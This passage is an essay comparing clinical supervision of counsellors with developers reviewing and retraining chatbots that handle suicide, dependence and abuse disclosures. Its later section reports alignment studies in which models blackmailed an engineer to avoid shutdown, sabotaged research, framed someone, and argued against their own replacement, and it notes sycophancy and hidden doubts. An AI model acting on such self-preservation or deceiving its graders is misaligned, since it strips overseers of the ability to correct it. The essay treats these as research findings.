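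The notice says that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The contact can open further details, which explain that the user discussed suicide, but OpenAI doesn't send the conversation itself.

This does part of the second job. A person has reviewed this user's case, and a friend may call that evening because of what the reviewer concluded. The user has also agreed to this in advance and chosen who will be told, so much of the objection to calling the police doesn't apply here.

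The reviewer alerts a third party but does not advise the model on its next reply. Suppose a reviewer notices that ChatGPT keeps offering the same helpline to a user who has already said she won't ring it. A counsellor's supervisor would tell the counsellor to stop offering it and ask what happened the last time she rang. OpenAI describes no way for the reviewer to give the model that advice, and someone who sends a message every minute could receive 60 more replies without it before the target hour is up. Passing the advice on seems technically feasible, since Anthropic's classifiers can already add instructions to an ongoing conversation, and a reviewer's note could presumably be added the same way.

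The feature also helps only people who have someone to name. Marta might have named Ana, but Ana isn't speaking to her. The feature responds only to self-harm, so a user sliding into mania or dependence won't trigger it.

For teenagers, OpenAI has the parental alerts instead. A lawsuit filed in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life at about 2:10 a.m. one day in March and died 23 days later, and that nobody alerted them. If they are right, there was time for even a very slow review, but a review target, even one of one hour, only matters for cases that reach a reviewer.

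### What a delayed fix costs

Most users will never have a reviewer look at their conversation, so they depend on how quickly the developer improves the model for everyone. The cost of waiting is roughly:

affected user-weeks = weekly users × share who raise the subject × share whose conversation goes wrong × weeks until the fix

OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 and estimated that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week. If a fault spoiled the conversation for a hypothetical 5% of them, it would affect 60,000 people a week.

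A real fault can serve as a guide to the length of the delay. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Its October update, about nine weeks later, included work on this. On 28 April 2026, 35 weeks after the acknowledgement, OpenAI reported that it had strengthened how ChatGPT recognises warning signs across long conversations. The total depends heavily on how much the October update achieved. The table assumes that the April changes removed whatever remained of the fault.

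| Effect of the October update on the fault | Affected user-weeks |
|---|---|
| Removed it | 60,000 × 9 = 540,000 |
| Removed 65% of it | 540,000 + 21,000 × 26 = 1,086,000 |
| No effect | 60,000 × 35 = 2,100,000 |

The 65% in the middle row is OpenAI's estimate of how much the October update reduced bad responses about suicide in real use, but nobody has shown that it applies to long conversations. In that row, the 26 weeks after the update account for as much damage as the nine weeks before it, so half the damage may still be to come when a developer announces a large improvement and moves on to other work.

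Someone who writes for ten weeks counts as ten user-weeks, and most of these users would come to no serious harm. The figures may also be too low. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and it must have noticed the weakness before announcing it, since it wrote in August 2025 that it had learned of the problem "over time".

However, rushing a new fix could make other conversations worse. Unlike the GPT-4o rollback, which restored an earlier version of the model, a new fix needs training and testing.

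### Identified and statistical people

An identified person is someone whose conversation a staff member is reviewing. Statistical people are those the same fault will hurt next month, whom nobody can name yet. When staff can't help both, they need a way to choose between them.

The case for putting statistical people first starts with how many more of them can be helped. Suppose ten employees can spend a week either following up with individual users, at an hour each, or working on the fix so that it is released a week sooner. Following up would reach 400 people, while the earlier fix would spare 60,000 people a badly handled conversation. Each follow-up would have to do 150 times as much good as each better conversation to match the earlier fix. A follow-up might do that much good for someone in immediate danger, but not for most of the 400.

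The people in the larger group are just as real. One of them may be in as much danger as Adam Raine was, except that nobody has read her transcript. If staff favour the user they happen to have read about, who gets help depends on which transcripts were randomly sampled. Follow-up also requires strangers to read and act on private messages, which many users would hate.

People who favor helping the identified person can argue from how the risk is spread, without relying on the fact that a name and a story move people more than a number does. Suppose one user has a 1 in 10 chance of dying this week, and 1,000 others each have an extra 1 in 10,000 chance because of a fault in the model. Staff can remove either risk but not both. Each risk amounts to 0.1 expected deaths. But any of the thousand could reasonably accept her tiny risk so that the user in real danger gets help, while nobody could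 reasonably ask that user to accept a 1 in 10 chance of dying to spare the others their tiny risks.

The developer is also involved, because its product took part in the conversation and may have made things worse, and its employee now knows what the user wrote. A doctor who sees a patient collapse during a drug trial has to help that patient as well as record the collapse for the benefit of future patients. If staff learn from a user's crisis but don't help her, they have used her trouble to improve a product.

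The argument from concentrated risk is strongest when the expected deaths are equal. If the fault affected 10,000 people instead of 1,000, fixing it would prevent one expected death, while helping the individual would prevent 0.1. A company that chose the individual in ten such cases could expect about nine more deaths than one that chose the fix. At some point preventing more deaths has to take priority, and people who care about fairness to the worst-off disagree about where that point is.

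A large developer rarely faces such a stark choice, because the people who review flagged conversations mostly aren't the people who train models, and the company can pay for both. The identified person's claim to help seems strongest once an employee has read the conversation and believes that person is in danger, because helping then takes little effort and the company can't claim it didn't know. But if the duty began only at that point, a company could avoid it by not reading any conversations. So the duty also has to include a reasonable effort to look, at least for the gravest risks.

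Deciding how hard staff should look for cases is harder, because finding more of them reduces users' privacy and produces more false alarms. Trusted Contact avoids part of the problem by asking users beforehand to name a contact. It leaves out users who never signed up, some because they had nobody to name.

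## Whether a model revised by review has been supervised

Review rarely helps the user whose conversation revealed a fault, but a developer could reply that it still does most of what supervision is for. A supervisor also improves a counsellor's work with clients she hasn't met yet, and a revised model does that for millions of people. The argument that review can take supervision's place goes like this:

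1. Supervision is valuable because it corrects a practitioner's conduct.
2. Review finds faults in a model's conduct.
3. Revision corrects those faults in every later conversation.
4. So review followed by revision does the work of supervision, and does it for far more people.

The conclusion follows only if correcting conduct is all that makes supervision valuable. If supervision is also valuable for other reasons, the premises show at most that review provides part of that value.

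### What supervisors don't hear

There is good evidence that review finds faults, and supervision is worse at finding them than many people would expect. In 1996, Ladany and colleagues asked trainee psychologists what they had kept from their supervisors and why. Cook, Welfare and Romero report that 97.2% of the trainees had withheld something. The most common kinds of withheld information included clinical mistakes, negative reactions to the supervisor, personal issues and worries about evaluation.

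That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because nobody tells a supervisor everything. Žvelc and Žvelc report in *Supervisees' experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision* that Ladany and colleagues thought it was good for trainees to leave out some personal matters, because trainees have to set priorities. Hidden clinical mistakes are more serious because they affect clients directly.

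In their own survey, Cook and colleagues asked counselling interns from 14 institutions to describe a time when they had decided not to tell their current supervisor something they thought was significant. Of the 110 who answered, 66 gave an example. Fifteen of these examples were clinical mistakes, and 16 were observations about clients. The most common reason was wanting to make a good impression, which 12 interns gave. Eight thought their supervisor wasn't competent.

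About one in seven interns therefore described hiding a mistake, and the true share could be higher because each intern gave only one example. In the studies that Cook, Welfare and Jones cite, between 60% and 97.2% of trainees withheld something. But supervisors grade trainees, so these studies are weaker evidence about counsellors who qualified years ago.

Supervisees also leave things out without meaning to. *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision* (Hess, Knox and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes deliberate withholding from being unsure what to share or unable to convey how complicated the situation is. The counsellor in the invented case, for example, left out her weekend emails without trying to hide them.

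Hess and colleagues interviewed 14 interns about something significant they had deliberately withheld from their supervisors. The eight who had good relationships with them mostly held back personal reactions to clients. Interns in both good and bad supervisory relationships said their silence had harmed their relationships with clients.

A transcript includes what a practitioner would hide and what she wouldn't think to mention. Some supervisors get the same advantage by listening to recordings, but they have time for only a few.

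Review can also reveal faults that appear too rarely for any single supervisor to notice. Suppose one client in 2,000 mentions in passing that she has stopped taking her heart pills, and counsellors tend to miss the remark. A supervisor whose ten supervisees each see 50 new clients a year would have one such client among their cases every four years. The supervisor would probably never hear about it, because a counsellor who missed the remark wouldn't repeat it. At the same rate, a million chatbot conversations would include about 500 such remarks, enough for reviewers to see that the model keeps missing them.

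### Doubts that come before any fault

The counsellor in the invented case went to supervision because she couldn't tell trust from dependence, though nobody had found a fault in her work. Review usually begins when someone other than the model notices a problem, so it doesn't obviously do supervision's third job, answering the practitioner's doubts. Part of supervision's value is in helping someone before she makes a mistake, which is a problem for the premise that supervision is valuable because it corrects conduct.

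The studies of trainees weaken this objection a little, because they suggest that supervisees keep many of their doubts to themselves. A model might also be able to report doubts by writing the developer a short note after some conversations, such as "I couldn't tell whether this user was joking about not eating." Software could group the notes, and clinicians could answer the most common ones. A list of the hundred most common doubts would probably be a better agenda for an advisory council than a slide presentation.

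Some evidence suggests that developers can train a model to be more open about uncertainty. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for 15 traits, including expressing uncertainty and staying open to redirection. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, its average score rose to 0.607, compared with 0.406 for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. But recent models were still relatively weak at explaining their own thinking.

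The researchers also found that models which explained their thinking better tended to be more accurate about facts. But a reviewer would need to know whether a single model's doubtful answers are the ones it gets wrong, and this comparison between models doesn't show that.

Suppose a model mishandles 100 of 10,000 conversations and writes notes about 500, including 60 of the ones it mishandled. A reviewer who reads those 500 will find a mishandled conversation 12% of the time, compared with 1% in a random sample. But the reviewer would miss the 40 conversations that the model mishandled without expressing any doubt, and those are the mistakes a practitioner most needs someone else to catch. Reviewers would therefore still need to read random samples as well.

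Training could also make the notes less honest. Interns hide their doubts partly to impress the people who grade them. A model doesn't have an intern's career concerns, but training may still teach it to leave out its doubts if graders prefer confident answers.

The clinicians' answers would also arrive after the chatbot had replied to the user. A counsellor who is unsure can often hold back until she has seen her supervisor, but a chatbot normally answers within seconds. In an ordinary conversation, its best way to settle a doubt is to ask the user.

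### The same words from two people

Suppose Priya and Helen send a chatbot the same message: "I have to tell my partner something tonight and I'm dreading it. Can you help me work out what to say?" Priya has accepted a job in another city. Helen's partner has started hitting her, so she is going to stay with her mother, but she doesn't mention the violence.

A taxonomy that classifies messages by their wording has to put the two women's messages in the same category. Neither message shows signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on AI, the three areas OpenAI's October 2025 work covered. If the taxonomy defines a good answer as a warm, clear script for a difficult conversation, a grader would approve the same script for both women. That script might be what Priya needs, but Helen could use it to tell a violent man, alone and face to face, that she is leaving him.

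Adding a category for possible domestic abuse wouldn't distinguish Priya from Helen either. If the category includes this message, Priya gets a helpline she doesn't need, and if it doesn't, Helen gets only the script. A helpline banner could also put Helen in danger if her partner checks her phone.

A supervisor would ask the counsellor what the client was dreading and whether she had been afraid of her partner before. If the counsellor didn't know, she could ask the client at the next session.

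A model can immediately ask, "What are you most worried he'll do?" Priya might answer that he'll sulk for a week, and Helen that he'll stop her from leaving. The two conversations would then differ, although the model followed the same policy in both.

This answers much of the objection well. A general policy doesn't have to give everyone the same advice, because the policy can be to find out more first. Askell and Carlsmith's exercise of imagining a thousand people sending the same message also favours asking. If 20 of them were in Helen's position, the other 980 would have to answer one extra question, which most of them would probably find natural.

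Helen might still write that he'll just be upset. A counsellor who had seen her for months might remember that she had cancelled twice and no longer talked about her friends, and a supervisor might ask why. A model can pick up some of this from earlier messages, and Anthropic found that its newer models were better at using them to look past people's first account of a problem. But the model has only what Helen typed, and she may have been choosing her words carefully for a long time.

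Developers also have to reward the model for asking questions. A grader who sees only the first reply may prefer a finished script to a question, which may be one reason OpenAI found in its tests that models still have difficulty asking for the right context. A better test would use simulated users who reveal the danger only when the model asks about it. It would also include plenty of users like Priya and count how often the model asks them unnecessary questions. Otherwise the model might learn to question every user, whether or not it needs to.

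### Reasons or approved responses

Suppose reviewers decide that Claude shouldn't promise lonely users that it will always be there for them. A model trained only on better answers might drop that promise and write, "You can talk to me any time, day or night." The new sentence has the same problem, because instant replies might give someone less reason to ring anyone else. A counsellor whose supervisor had explained this would see the problem. If revision teaches a model only which responses its graders approve, it doesn't develop the model's judgment, which is the fifth job of supervision.

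Anthropic tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), although the fault was very different. In fictional tests, Claude models from 2025 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often each version misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

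| Additional training examples | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The model behaves well and reasons about its ethics and values (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
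| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

In every example in the 30-million-token training set that reduced misconduct only to 15%, the model behaved well in a situation very like the tests. To get examples with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to think carefully and be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so the new version learned from the reasoning without seeing the instructions.

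The advice examples were the most efficient, even though the model faced no temptation in them. In each one, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude helped them think it through. Trainee counsellors learn in a similar way when they discuss a colleague's case. The model trained on these examples also did best in a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass three tests.

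These results don't prove that the reasons made the difference. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, which could have improved the advice in several ways at once. "Reasoning" here also means the explanation the model gives in its answer, so the study can't show that the model acts on those reasons. Refraining from blackmail is also very different from noticing that a user is becoming dependent.

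A small outside experiment gives another reason for caution. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put a box around its answers to maths questions, then checked whether it also boxed answers to other questions. With examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%. But with a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes, the rate was still 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. The sentence about boxes also stated the rule without giving a reason for it.

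Graded answers can have broad effects too. In their experiment on traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues used graded conversations for only 5% of their model's training. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests that they hadn't built for the purpose and became significantly worse on three. When they used only health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

So what the graders look for may matter more than the choice between graded answers and stated principles. If they check whether Claude said "always", it learns to avoid that word. It may learn something closer to the supervisor's point about the emails if they instead check, across thousands of different conversations, whether each reply supports the user's other relationships.

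Giving a model reasons for good behavior sometimes has little effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on 230,000 documents that show fictional AI systems behaving well and explain their choices. The model did better on questions that closely resembled the documents, but in realistic conversations it did about as well as a model trained on stories of AI systems behaving badly. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AI systems, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Perhaps it helped that many of their documents described the particular character they wanted the model to have, but the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

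Later training can also undo what a model learned from review. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving a model reasons for its rules made little difference once further training rewarded it for breaking them. In the GPT-4o update, user ratings similarly pushed the model towards sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification already warned against it.

A model that has learned its developer's principles still needs judgment to apply them. For example, supporting a user's relationships can conflict with respecting her choices when she says she is happier without her friends. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another, and found thousands of cases where the specification contradicted itself or was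 open to interpretation.

Researchers have begun to train this skill directly. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five models trained to draft an answer, check it against a list of principles and revise it. The list changed from one question to the next, so memorising a fixed set wouldn't have worked. When the principles were ones the models had never seen, an automated judge preferred their answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their instructions. The advantage extended to medical and financial questions, which weren't part of the training. If this works as well in sensitive conversations, clinicians could give a model a new principle and expect the model to apply it with some skill, without retraining.

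Clinicians could also give reasons when they grade. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) turned people's reasons for preferring one answer to another into written principles, and added principles based on people's general views about AI. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one produced without these reasons. Such reasons could help when clinicians disagree. If 30 out of 100 would ask a user about her week before asking about suicide, their reasons might show when that is better, which a majority vote would hide.

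Revision can therefore teach a model more than a list of approved responses, at least when the training includes good explanations and nothing later rewards the opposite. But it isn't reliable enough for a developer to assume it has worked. The only way to find out is to test the model on cases that look different from its training cases, much as a supervisor learns whether a counsellor has understood by seeing how she handles the next client.

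### One mistake for everyone

A model can generalize a mistaken lesson as widely as a good one. In another of their experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on arguments for keeping it running, and the version trained on the most explicit arguments also argued most strongly against its own replacement in new situations. If clinicians gave a chatbot a bad reason for a good rule, the chatbot might apply that reason where they never intended it.

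Suppose 1,000 supervisors each have a 5% chance of giving bad advice about late-night emails. About 50 will, and the clients of the other 950 will be unaffected. If a developer has the same 5% chance of revising a model badly, there is a 5% chance that every relevant user gets the bad advice and a 95% chance that nobody does. The average harm is the same, but the worst case is far worse. The developer's mistake could also be harder to recognise, because there would be no unaffected users for comparison.

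A staged release addresses this well. The developer gives the new version to 1% of users, compares them with everyone else, and expands the release only if those users are doing well. With 800 million weekly users, the first stage would include 8 million people. By OpenAI's estimate, about 12,000 of them would show signs of heightened attachment, which is plenty for a comparison.

Choosing what to compare and for how long is difficult. The GPT-4o update did well in its small trial because the trial measured what users liked. A one-week trial would also miss dependence that takes two months to develop, so the developer would need to keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months.

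Human supervisors also share mistakes, since many of them trained on the same textbooks. Some members of a profession keep making a mistake for years after the profession discovers it, while a developer can correct its model for everyone once it has a better version. The risk of shared error is a strong reason to release changes slowly and keep the old model available, but not to stop reviewing and revising.

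### Who answers for one conversation

If Helen's partner attacks her after she follows the chatbot's script, her sister may want to know who decided that the script was good advice. In counselling, the sister could name that person, usually the counsellor. With a chatbot, a grader may have approved a similar script a year earlier and a manager approved the release, but nobody at the company knew about Helen.

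The company can still be responsible. Corporate liability has some advantages over a complaint against a counsellor. A large company can pay more compensation and can change the advice that everyone else gets, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to look for dangerous scripts before anyone uses them. Helen's sister also wouldn't have to work out which employee made the mistake.

But she would have to show that the company was legally at fault and that the script contributed to the attack. OpenAI disputes this kind of claim in the Raine case, where the family has months of transcripts. A developer could also argue that its model gave a sensible answer to the question Helen asked. Smaller harms will rarely reach a court. If a chatbot helps someone drift away from her friends over a winter, she may never think of it as an injury.

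Liability also comes after the harm. The counsellor's responsibility for her client was part of the reason she spent Thursday's session on the emails, before any harm was done. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to reduce dangerous conversations, but this doesn't make it any employee's job to think about Helen.

Developers could make responsibility less anonymous by putting a named clinician in charge of each sensitive policy. The clinician responsible for relationship advice would approve changes, publish the reasons for them and answer complaints. Helen's sister could then write to someone able to explain why the chatbot offered a script before asking what Helen was afraid of. This would be a clear improvement, and the clinician might change the policy because of her letter, but would not have heard of Helen until the letter arrived.
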